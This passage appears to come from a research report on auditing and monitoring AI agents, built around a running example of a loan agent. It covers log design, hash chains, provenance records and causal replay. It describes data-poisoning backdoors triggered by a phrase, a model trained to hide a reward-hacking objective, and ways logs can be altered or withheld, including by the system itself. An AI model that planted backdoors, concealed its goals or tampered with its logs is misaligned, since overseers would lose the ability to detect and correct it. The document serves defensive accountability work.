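These examples assume that the monitor sees every relevant event. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines monitorability for an observer who sees only some of them. A rule is monitorable for her if, whatever she has seen so far, some further observation would let her know whether the run keeps the rule.

In the loan case, the agent's provider might see only the payments and the lender only the approvals. Neither could tell alone whether the payment rule was followed, but together they could if both records identify the loan. In the lecture notes, what can be decided from a record also depends on what the system can do. If the payment software cannot release money without an approval, someone who sees only the payments can infer that an officer approved them.

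An investigator who arrives months later is also a partial observer. A live monitor's verdict may be inconclusive because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so watching for longer can help. The investigator can't learn more by watching, and her question may be undecidable because nobody recorded the events it depends on.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record of an agent's run must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each condition corresponds to one part of the verdict: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. The table gives an example of how the lender's record could fail each condition.

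| Condition | Auditor's question | Possible failure in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists the call to the scoring tool but omits the income figure |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier payment attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for the officer's approval |
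| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the payment tool but not whoever started the payment |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | The lender's staff can edit entries unnoticed |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways, by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and by the share of necessary fields preserved for each of those actions. Both are needed because a log that lists every tool call without its contents scores 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. They also acknowledge that an auditor can't determine from their measure of lifecycle coverage whether a missing phase went unrecorded or never happened. If the log contains no approval phase, the approving officer may have been bypassed, or the software may not log approvals. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and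 end of each phase may be necessary.

Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, and Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of it. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change entries undetected. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, hashes link the entries, so changing an entry invalidates the links after it. A signed log also lets outsiders verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

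A run counts as auditable if it reaches a threshold on each of several measures covering the five conditions. The paper gives no guidance on setting these thresholds, so a lender could classify its agent as auditable by setting them low. Nian and colleagues also have no formal proof that the five conditions are enough, and they suggest that robots or systems with real-time safety constraints might require more.

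### One missing field

Their formal result concerns rules that a machine can check, such as "a payment requires prior approval". The record can show that the agent complied with such a rule, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecidable. The question is undecidable if a field needed to decide it is missing from the record of every step that could have supplied that field. In the payment example, the relevant steps include approvals as well as payments. The proof is that the recorded fields, even taken together, do not include everything needed to decide the rule.

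For the lender's payment rule, *F* might consist of the loan's identifier, the time of payment, the approver and the time of approval. Suppose the log records the time, amount and recipient of each payment under the loan's identifier, but has no field for approval. An auditor can't tell from this log whether officers approved the payments, however many payments it covers. She also can't treat the missing field as evidence against the lender, because the log would look the same if officers had approved every payment.

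The result applies only if the field is missing from every relevant entry. If the payment entries lack it but a separate entry gives the approver, the time and the loan's identifier, the auditor can match the two and decide whether the rule was followed. The result also doesn't apply to a log that records approvals for some payments but not others, though the auditor still can't decide whether the payments with unrecorded approvals followed the rule.

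Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from their definition of decidability. That definition is also slightly too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose the agent must have approval for each payment and may never pay out more than €50,000. A payment of €60,000 breaks the rule whether or not it was approved, but if the log has no approval field, the definition classes the rule as undecidable. Treating the two requirements as separate rules avoids this.

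The result is still useful to anyone designing a log, because no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace in the surviving record. Similarly, if the lender signs its log today, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since then, but not that nobody changed it last month.

For many important rules, a machine can't decide whether an agent complied by checking that certain fields are present in the record. Nian and colleagues give the example that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Whether a disclosure breaks this rule depends on what the text means and what its readers already know.

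### Why a complete sequence need not reveal the cause

An auditor might have a complete and trustworthy record of the loan agent's steps and still be unable to say what caused a refusal. The trace shows that the agent retrieved a credit file, read a news article about the applicant's employer and then called the scoring tool. To tell whether the article affected the decision, she needs to know what would have happened without it, but the trace contains only the run that took place.

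She could replay the run with one step changed. But many agents make partly random choices, so the later steps might come out differently even if the changed step had no influence on them. Mahale shows how misleading this can be with an artificial chain of four steps. He knows which steps matter because he constructed the chain himself. Each step takes the value 0 or 1:

- Step 0 takes either value with equal probability and affects nothing.
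- Step 1, a retrieval, takes either value with equal probability and is the decisive step.
- Step 2 takes either value with equal probability and affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1's value with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it.

The outcome is half of step 1's value plus half of step 3's. In the recorded run, steps 0 to 3 took the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

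To measure a step's effect, Mahale draws a new value for that step, keeps the earlier steps as they were and reruns the later ones. The effect is the average outcome of such replays minus the recorded outcome. He compares two ways of handling chance in the later steps, which give these results:

| Step | Role | Effect if later steps choose afresh | Effect if later steps keep their original random draws |
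|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When later steps are resampled, replaying from step 0 also gives step 1 a new random value. The average outcome drops to 0.5, which is 0.50 below the recorded outcome. Replaying from step 1 has the same effect. Replaying from step 2 keeps step 1 at 1, and step 3 copies step 1 nine times in ten, so the average outcome is 0.95. The effect is −0.05, the same as for step 3. Mahale proves that the effects of inert steps match those of active ones in this way on every run of the chain. No cut-off on effect size could therefore separate them.

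His second measure removes the false effects by reusing the random draws from the original run. Changing step 0 now leaves step 1 unchanged, and the outcome stays at 1. Changing step 1 from 1 to 0 also changes step 3, which copies it, and the outcome falls to 0. Since the new value is 0 half the time, the average effect is −0.50.

But this measure fails when the original random draw makes step 3 reverse step 1's value, which happened in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. One of the two steps is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the value of step 1. The measured effect of step 1, the decisive step, is therefore exactly zero, the same as for the inert steps. More replays wouldn't help, because step 1's direct influence and its influence through step 3 cancel. Step 1 does affect the outcome, since the average outcome shifts by 0.25 if the replay holds step 3 at its recorded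 value and changes only step 1.

The one-in-ten figure should not be applied to real agents, because the cancellation occurs only if the two influences have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and found no such zeros. He kept the equal weights because they are the worst case for his own measure.

A zero can also be misleading if the lender's scoring tool applies a fixed formula. Rerunning the tool on the same figures then always gives the same score. Since the replay doesn't test a different score, it shows no effect, however important the score was.

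Even a measure that works may not identify "the cause", because people can mean different things by that phrase. Mahale compared his second measure with an existing rule that picks the last step at which the outcome was still open. The rule picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs, while his measure gave the retrieval the largest effect in 52 of them. In the loan case, one investigator might blame the retrieval that brought in the wrong income and another might blame the call that turned it into a refusal. Both could be right, because they would be using different definitions of "the cause".

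### Four levels of log

From these results, Mahale derives what a log would have to contain for different purposes. Each of his levels includes the requirements of the one before:

- L0 consists of technical documentation and whatever events the provider chooses to log. It is enough to monitor the system as a whole.
- At L1, an investigator can reconstruct the steps behind a particular decision. The log identifies the run and gives each step's order, type, inputs and outputs, along with the rule that produced the final decision.
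- At L2, she can replay the run with one step changed and the original randomness preserved. The log must also hold the key behind each random draw, the probabilities the model was choosing from, the software and hardware versions, and any outside data as it was when a tool read it. It must also say which tools are safe to run again.
- At L3, her conclusion about the cause can withstand a challenge. The log survives as long as the technical documentation, the documentation names who holds each part of a divided log, and any calculated shares of influence come with a count of the cases where the calculation was impossible.

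Mahale regards the step from L1 to L2 as the most important, because L2 is the first level at which the question "which component caused this?" can be answered. The AI Act doesn't require L2. Recording the keys for random draws takes no extra effort if developers plan for it, but nobody can add them afterwards, and the same is true of the approval field.

At L1, he requires the final decision to come from a recorded rule that doesn't involve a model, such as "refuse if the score is below 600". The loan case doesn't meet this requirement, because an officer reads a draft and uses her judgement. If a fixed rule produced the agent's recommendation, an investigator could estimate what caused the agent to recommend a refusal, but could not replay the officer's decision.

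Mahale's paper is a single-author preprint, and he has not run the method on a live system. He planned an experiment to compare the steps that ordinary logs make prominent with those that influenced a decision, but had no suitable system available. No provider has tried to meet his levels. The four-step example still shows that a complete sequence need not reveal a cause, and a reader can check it by hand. How often this prevents investigators from explaining real decisions is unknown.

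### Reconstructing what nobody could predict

Yampolskiy makes a more general argument that people cannot keep track of advanced AI. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

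The proof covers only an advanced system's actions, so it doesn't rule out using monitoring to foresee what the system will become able to do. A weak chess player can predict that a champion will win even if she can't predict the champion's moves. Similarly, an operator might foresee that a system will soon be able to break into a bank's network without being able to work out how.

The proof also equates predicting a decision with having the intelligence to make it, which is questionable. Someone with an exact copy of the system could run it on the same input, with the same random draws, and read off the decision without having the intelligence to make it. *On Controllability of AI* also accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. For example, a lender can plan for an agent that miscopies one income figure in 500 without knowing which figure will be wrong.

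The proof is about predicting a system's decisions, so it doesn't apply to reconstructing them afterwards. It depends on the inference that anyone who knows a decision is able to make it. That inference fails for recorded decisions, because an investigator can read in the log that the agent paid out a loan at 10:02 without being able to make that decision herself.

Unpredictability makes reconstruction harder indirectly, because developers have to choose the log's fields in advance. Suppose an agent finds a way to move money that they never thought of as a payment, such as issuing a refund on an existing loan. If the log doesn't record refund approvals, nobody can tell from it whether an officer approved this one. A capable enough system might also tamper with its own log, so the log would need protection from the system as well as from the lender's staff. And an investigator might follow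 every step without understanding what the system was trying to achieve. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that this would happen, since *On Controllability of AI* treats incomprehensibility as related to unpredictability but distinct from it.

### Being safe, knowing it and being accountable

The claim that safety requires monitorability has three possible meanings, and each needs a separate argument. It can mean that, without monitorability, a system can't *be* safe, nobody can *know* that it is safe, or nobody can be held accountable when it isn't.

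Logically, a system can be safe without being monitorable. Whether the loan agent ever makes an unapproved payment doesn't depend on whether anyone could find out. Bauer and colleagues make the related point that runtime verification detects violations but does not itself change what a program does. Records improve safety if a person or another program acts on them, for instance by blocking all payments after the first unapproved one. Monitorability may still be necessary in practice for systems with faults that people can only find and correct in use. Deciding whether it is requires evidence about such systems, not just a definition.

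Evidence that a system is safe doesn't always have to come from records of its runs. In model checking, engineers examine every possible run of a precise model of a system, and can establish that the system follows a rule before anyone switches it on. Systems often have too many possible states for this to be feasible, and it is far from feasible for an agent built on a large language model. For some rules, though, engineers don't need to check the whole agent. If the agent can pay only through a small, separate program that is meant to refuse any payment without an approval, they can verify that program instead.

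Without such a proof, the lender has to rely on tests and on experience with the agent in use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is not enough for assurance. Records of use add evidence from real applicants and from situations that testers did not think of. The lender can't tell from a log with no violations whether the agent will keep the payment rule in the future. But without records of use, or a proof that covers the rule, the lender couldn't establish that the agent has kept it so far. Monitorability therefore seems necessary, but not sufficient, for knowing that agents without such a proof are safe.

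The case is strongest for accountability. Nian and colleagues argue that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and auditability as the property that makes this possible. Under these definitions, a lender whose log lacks the approval field is not accountable for whether its officers approved the payments, unless other evidence, such as the officers' emails, shows whether they did.

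The law can also hold organisations accountable on much less evidence. Under strict liability, a lender would have to compensate people for harm done by its agent whether or not anyone was at fault. A victim would need to show that the agent harmed her, but not which step went wrong or whether an officer had approved it. She could win compensation even if the log was poor, and the lender would have a reason to prevent further harm. But the lender would still need the details missing from the log to find out what to fix.

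## Tests of records of training data and development

If the loan agent carries out every step correctly and still refuses the wrong people, an investigator needs records of the training data and the developers' choices. Several experiments indicate what she could find out, though most tested access to the data itself rather than to records about it.

### What a provenance record contains

Suppose the agent's provider trains its finished language model further for a particular job (fine-tuning), using 10 million documents from several suppliers. The table shows what the provenance record for one batch of these documents might contain.

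| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Supplier B, archive of personal-finance forums | Find everything else from that supplier |
| Licence | Model training allowed, resale forbidden | Check that the provider was entitled to use the text |
| Collection date | 3 February 2026 | Rule out text that someone wrote or altered later |
| Filters applied | Duplicates and very short posts removed | See what is missing, and why |
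| Version | Dataset 4.2 | Distinguish the data before and after a change |
| Hash | Fingerprint of the file | Detect later changes to the file |
| Training run and model | Run 118, model 7 | Find every model that learned from the batch |

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and with cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes how to build such a record. When a batch arrives, the provider checks it for malicious or inaccurate material and signs it digitally. An engineer who later filters or edits the batch saves the result as a new entry, documents the change and adds her own signature. The entries go into a signed ledger that can be added to but not altered. Before each training run, the provider verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the provider should abort the run and audit the whole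 database.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the record from the data to the finished system. Every entry has the same core fields, including identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can start from the model that was live on the day of a refusal, find the training run that produced it, and then find the dataset version and its suppliers. The trail also records people's decisions, such as approving a dataset or waiving a standard check, along with who made them and why. If the provider accepted Supplier B's batch without the usual review, the waiver should show who allowed it.

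Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source prototype, which shows that software can write such entries during training with few changes to existing code. They leave to future studies how auditors would use the entries and whether the entries change anyone's behaviour.

### Data that changes before training

Hashes help defend against split-view poisoning. Some large datasets, such as LAION-2B, are lists that point to material on other people's websites. When a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and replace the material. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains to poison a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the list's curator stored a hash of each original item, a developer who downloads a replacement can see that its hash doesn't match and discard it.

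A hash can't reveal malicious text that was already in the data when the curator computed the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot, which will then include the edits before volunteers can correct them. According to the NSA, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. The altered snapshot would still match its hash, but an investigator could use the collection date to look up which edits people made just before it.

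Text that developers collect from the open web has no curator and no original version to compare it with. The NSA suggests trusting such text only if it appears on many separate sites, and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Very little bad data may be enough to give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They planted a backdoor meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary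 text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work, such as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), considered attackers who control a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 260 million tokens, roughly 620 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

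In fine-tuning, which is closer to what the loan agent's provider does, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor in these tests made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

These results cast doubt on an NSA recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers a small number of poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. In these experiments, a larger share of clean data did not protect the model. But Souly and colleagues found that continuing to train on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened one backdoor, so the advice may work better for weakening a backdoor than for preventing one.

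The study covers a narrow set of backdoors and didn't test whether those planted in initial training survive the safety training that developers usually add. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Finding the bad documents

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect the dataset afterwards. But this requires the provider to have kept the data and to have a way to narrow the search. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* calls checking individual documents by hand "virtually impossible" at this scale.

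If 250 of the provider's 10 million documents are poisoned, that is one in 40,000. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/40,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

The investigator would have to read about 120,000 documents to have a 95% chance of coming across a bad one, and she would still have to recognise it.

Suppose that all 250 poisoned documents came from Supplier B, which delivered only 20,000 documents. If the record has a source field, the investigator can isolate that batch, in which one document in 80 is poisoned. A random sample of 300 documents from the batch has about a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. She could also have the provider retrain the model without the batch, which would remove the poison even if she never found it. Both methods only work if she has some reason to suspect Supplier B. If an attacker spread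 the documents over 250 unrelated websites, there would be no batch to isolate.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used training data to trace a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refused harmful requests but complied with about 7% of them when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The behaviour emerged in a late stage of training that used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. Twenty language models had written the responses and another model had graded them. In some pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

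To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity for its old and new responses to the same requests. They then ranked all the pairs by how strongly each pushed the model in the direction of that change, which cost about $30 in computing time. To test the ranking, they retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, and harmful responses fell by 63%. When they kept those pairs but switched which response was marked as better, harmful responses fell by 78%.

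Retraining provides causal evidence, which a ranking alone does not. But it didn't identify a small set of pairs responsible for the harmful responses, since the 30,000 pairs removed were about 8% of the data and some harmful responses remained without them. A source field showing which of the twenty models wrote each response might narrow the search further, because an investigator could then check whether the bad pairs came mainly from a few models. Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour thoroughly, because each test required repeating the whole training stage. They could run these tests only because OLMo's developers had released the data, the training software and the intermediate versions of the model.

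### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which teams tried to find an objective that the organisers had deliberately trained into a model. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The organisers had also trained the model to conceal the objective, so asking it directly was unlikely to work. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for auditing methods, three of the four teams found the objective.

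Rao and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence that monitoring depends on access to data. They quote Shah and colleagues, who say that "success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data" and that the team without data access failed. The other three teams succeeded.

This is some of the most direct evidence that training data can help people discover what a model is trying to do. But only one team failed, so the exercise can't separate the effect of the data from other differences between the teams, such as their skill or their access to the model. The organisers had also planted the objective through training, so there was something in the data to find. Xiao and Aranguri report criticism that models built for such tests can be unrealistically easy to diagnose. The teams also worked with samples of the text, and a record that listed only the source, licence and hash of each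 file might not have helped them.

### Tracing an output to training text

An investigator who finds a suspicious sentence in a model's answer may want to know where the model got it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents, for passages that match the model's answer word for word. The tool finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the least common wording and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found documents containing those words, and a user could follow a link to the original web page.

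Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a matching document as a cause of the output. Many documents may contain the same words, and the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on fragments of seven tokens but did much worse than a rival method on fragments longer than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that appear in many documents.

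Other methods try to estimate influence directly, by calculating how training on each document would change the model's parameters and whether that change would make the answer more likely. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on models they had fine-tuned on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of the right ones appeared in its top 50. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

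Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document is often confined to a few tokens, which the usual calculation underweights. If *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next token, training normally minimises −log *p*. The resulting change to the parameters is proportional to 1 − *p*, so a token the model has learned well produces almost no change, even if it contains the fact in question. Averaging over the whole document dilutes that token's contribution further. Yu and colleagues replaced the measure with −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which removes the factor 1 − *p*, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by a simpler method from 1% to 100%. Across several methods, the improvement was 35 to 72 percentage points.

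These corrections are promising, but in a poisoning case, where hundreds of documents teach the model the same thing, an investigator who relied on the uncorrected method might clear the documents responsible. A provider could also choose the method that suits it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could select whichever method supports a desired claim about the data's influence, even after other methods had given negative results.

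### Causes and false entries

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation". A provenance record shows that a document was in the data for run 118, but not whether it changed how the model behaves. Sometimes no single document is the cause. Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned documents where 250 would be enough. Removing any one of them, or any hundred, leaves the backdoor intact, while removing all 500 would prevent it. To confirm this, the provider has to retrain the model without the documents, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

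False source data is a more serious problem because it can mislead an investigator who makes no mistakes. Supplier B might buy posts from an unknown seller and record them as its own archive. The signature would be genuine and the hash would match, since neither depends on whether the entry is true. If the investigator later suspected the seller, a search of the source field would not find these posts. The provider might then remove the wrong batch and retrain.

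The NSA recommends that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A supplier that never checked the data could sign this honestly. The NSA also suggests that developers provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which is harder to satisfy with an empty promise. Signed entries are also of some use later, because a supplier can't easily deny having made an entry that turns out to be false.

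### Why developers withhold training data

Researchers give several reasons why developers don't share their data. Ojewale and colleagues mention contracts, privacy and trade secrets. Liu and colleagues note that training data is often proprietary, and that a tool like theirs makes it easier to find copyrighted, personal or toxic text in that data. These concerns are legitimate. A supplier may have sold its archive on condition that nobody else sees it, and someone whose forum posts are in the data has reason not to want them searchable.

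OLMo shows that a developer can release everything, and the release let people outside the Allen Institute trace a fault that standard safety tests miss. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't help a provider whose contracts forbid such a release.

For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies publish signed references to their private records, with version identifiers, hashes and short summaries. The lender could then check that the dataset its provider shows to an auditor is the one the provider registered for the model. This keeps the text private, but it also means that the lender can't search the text, and the lender can't tell from a hash of 10 million documents whether 250 of them are poisoned.

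Auditors with confidential access to the data could answer more of the questions in these experiments. They could search Supplier B's batch, or read samples as the teams in the hidden-objective exercise did, without the provider making anything public. The provider would have to negotiate the right to grant this access when it buys the data, and keep the text for as long as someone might need to investigate the model.

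## Tests of logs of actions and outputs

An investigator can learn from training records why a scoring tool rates some people low, but needs the log of the run to learn why the lender's agent sent the tool an income of €1,900 for an applicant who earns €2,900.

### The entries for one refusal

The log needs only one copy of any information that applies to the whole run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects failed agent runs whose traces begin with the task, the system's name and design, and the agents' instructions and tools. The lender would add the application number and the exact version of the language model.

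Ojewale and colleagues use an invented case to suggest further fields to log. In it, a bank's mortgage chatbot recommends a product that doesn't suit the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and generation settings it used, and who approved the release and any emergency fixes. Ojewale and colleagues say many companies have this information scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) also call for versioned policies and documented updates to an agent's memory. Memory matters because an agent that keeps notes between applications could carry a mistake from one applicant to the next.

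Each step then gets its own entry. Chen and colleagues record the step's number, the agent that acted, everything it received as input and what it produced. For tool calls, they also record the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded. The log of the disputed refusal might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Follows from | Who or what acted | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
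| 1 | 10:02:01 | – | Lender's software | Starts the run for application 2093, with model 7 and instructions 14 |
| 2 | 10:02:03 | 1 | Agent | Requests the applicant's credit file |
| 3 | 10:02:04 | 2 | Credit-file service | Returns the file, with a monthly income of €2,900 |
| 4 | 10:02:09 | 3 | Agent | Calls the scoring tool with a monthly income of €1,900 |
| 5 | 10:02:10 | 4 | Scoring tool | Returns a score of 571, using formula 5.1 |
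| 6 | 10:02:15 | 5 | Agent | Drafts a refusal that cites debts relative to income |
| 7 | 10:04:20 | 6 | Loan officer 12 | Approves the draft without edits |
| 8 | 10:04:21 | 7 | Lender's software | Sends the letter and closes the run |

Entries 3 and 4 show that the credit file had the right income but the agent sent the wrong one. Entry 7 shows that the officer approved the draft about two minutes after the agent wrote it. The lender could also log when the officer opens the credit file, though that wouldn't prove she read it.

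The "follows from" column is necessary because the agent may be handling dozens of applications at once. If it made four scoring calls at 10:02:09, the times alone wouldn't show which score belonged to which applicant. The scoring company's log needs the application number too.

Delegation makes the links harder to record. Suppose the loan agent asks a second agent to confirm the applicant's job, and the second agent queries a payroll service. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing authorisation software typically records only the most recent caller. The payroll service's record would identify the second agent, but not the loan agent it was working for or the officer who started the task. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain and giving each delegate less authority than whoever delegated to it. The second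 agent might have permission to read one applicant's payroll record for ten minutes, and an investigator could check whether it had exceeded that permission.

Operators also have to decide which software writes the log. An agent that kept its own log could omit a step or misreport it. Chen and colleagues put a separate program between the agents and their language models. The program copied every request and response, along with the tool interactions that followed, and developers didn't have to modify the agents. Such a program can record only what passes through it, so the log will be missing any tool calls an agent makes by another route.

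### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Suppose that, after the complaint, someone at the lender changes the income in entry 4 from €1,900 to €2,900. The log would then seem to show that the scoring tool received the right income and still returned 571, which would make the refusal look justified. A hash chain makes this change detectable:

1. The software computes a hash of the first entry and stores it.
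2. For every later entry, it computes a hash from that entry and the previous hash together.
3. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all the hashes in order and compares them with the stored ones.

In symbols, if *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function, the stored hash is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

A toy hash can illustrate this, using only the figures in entries 3, 4 and 5. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry's figure and dividing by 997. The first calculation uses zero as the previous hash.

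| Entry | Original figure | Stored hash | Figure after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 906 | 2,900 | 906 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 76 | 2,900 | 79 |
| 5 | 571 | 933 | 571 | 29 |

The hash of entry 5 no longer matches, although nobody changed that entry, because it depends on the hash of entry 4. In a longer log, the hashes of the later entries would not match either.

The toy hash is easy to defeat. An income of €2,897 in entry 4 gives the same hash as €1,900 because the two differ by 997. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

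Even with SHA-256, someone who controls the whole log could change entry 4 and then recompute every later hash. In the example, they would overwrite 76 and 933 with 79 and 29, and the chain would be consistent again. Digital signatures make this harder. The software signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A forger without the private key can compute the new hash, 29, but can't sign it.

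Signing the hash doesn't help if the forger works for the lender and has access to the key, because they can sign the altered log. The lender can guard against this by sending each signed hash to an outside party, such as an auditor, soon after the run. Once the auditor has the hash 933, the lender can't pass off a log that ends in 29 as the original.

Tallam built and tested the core component of such a system and reports that its tamper evidence worked exactly as designed. Tallam leaves a full evaluation with working agents to future research.

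### What a valid chain can hide

A hash chain protects only the entries that the software wrote. If the software never logged the call to the scoring tool, it would compute the next hash from the entry before the gap, and the auditor's check would succeed. The check would also succeed if an entry was false when it was written, for instance because the software writes "approved by officer 12" whenever a draft has waited an hour.

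The check also does not detect deletions from the end of a log. The first five entries of the loan log form a valid chain, so an auditor who received only those might conclude that the agent had stopped after scoring. A closing entry, such as entry 8, prevents this mistake if the auditor knows to expect one. The lender could also keep two complete logs and show a different one to each auditor. Both logs would pass the check, and the auditors would discover the deception only if they compared hashes.

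Independent records can reveal some missing events. If the scoring company charged the lender for 412 calls in a day and the lender's log contains 411, either the company overcharged or the log is missing a call. The lender can't make this check for actions that leave no record outside its own systems, such as an officer's approval.

### The cost of recording, and the case for blocking instead

The delay from logging can be small. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, Aegis scans the arguments for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. It records the tool, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain.

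In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so a loan applicant wouldn't notice the added delay, but it could matter for a system that has to react within milliseconds. The test did not measure the cost of storing complete credit files for years or the time officers spend reviewing held calls.

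In the same tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence in their paper comes from tools they built themselves. The 48 attacks are also a small sample, and real attackers can try methods that aren't in it.

Nian and colleagues argue that the lender needs records even if a program can stop harmful actions, since someone still has to explain the blocked actions, trace the allowed ones and find out who overrode a block. They are replying to an objection these results suggest, that the lender might do better to invest in stopping harmful actions than in documenting them afterwards.

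The objection holds for harms that are irreversible and that the lender can describe in advance. A program that blocks unapproved payments is more useful than a perfect log of them. But blocking works only for actions that someone has thought to forbid. The call with the wrong income was an ordinary call to a permitted tool with a plausible figure, so Aegis would probably have allowed it. The lender could add a rule that the income in the call must match the one in the credit file, but to know it needed this rule, it would first have to learn, most likely from the log, that the agent sometimes miscopies incomes.

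Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. Tallam gives the example of an agent that may normally send messages outside the company, but not after reading confidential material in the same session. The software can enforce this rule only if it keeps track of what the agent has read. A temporary record would be enough, so the example doesn't show that the lender needs a permanent log. With a program like Aegis, the lender can use the same software to record actions and block them.

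### Finding the step that went wrong

The loan log has eight entries, and anyone who compares two of them can see the mistake. Logs of more complex tasks can have more than 100 steps, and researchers have tested whether language models can find the mistakes in them.

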